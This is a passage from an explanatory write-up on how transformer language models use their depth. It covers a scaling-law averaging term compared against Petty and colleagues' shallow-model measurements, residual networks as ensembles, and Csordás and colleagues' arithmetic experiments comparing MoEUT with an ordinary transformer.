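The findings weaken the claim that language models gain from dozens of layers because language has dozens of levels, but they provide much less evidence about the first few layers. With the Chinchilla values, the term c_ℓ/ℓ would make a one-layer model about 2.9 nats worse than a 24-layer model. Petty and colleagues measured a difference of about 0.7 nats at 374 million weights, so the averaging formula does not describe very shallow models. Most of the improvement they measured came from the first few added layers, where induction heads and other circuits spanning only a few layers first become possible.

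These measurements also don't cover convolutional networks, where shallow networks trained to imitate a deep one still did better with extra layers. Andreas Veit and colleagues argued in 2016 that residual image networks behave like ensembles of shallow ones, so averaging may matter in those networks too.

Training and architecture can also change how a transformer uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million weights from scratch on arithmetic, and all of them used more layers for later steps of a calculation, unlike the pretrained Llama models. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT reached 63% accuracy and an ordinary transformer 48% when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict the questions as well, MoEUT reached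 36% and the ordinary transformer 41%.
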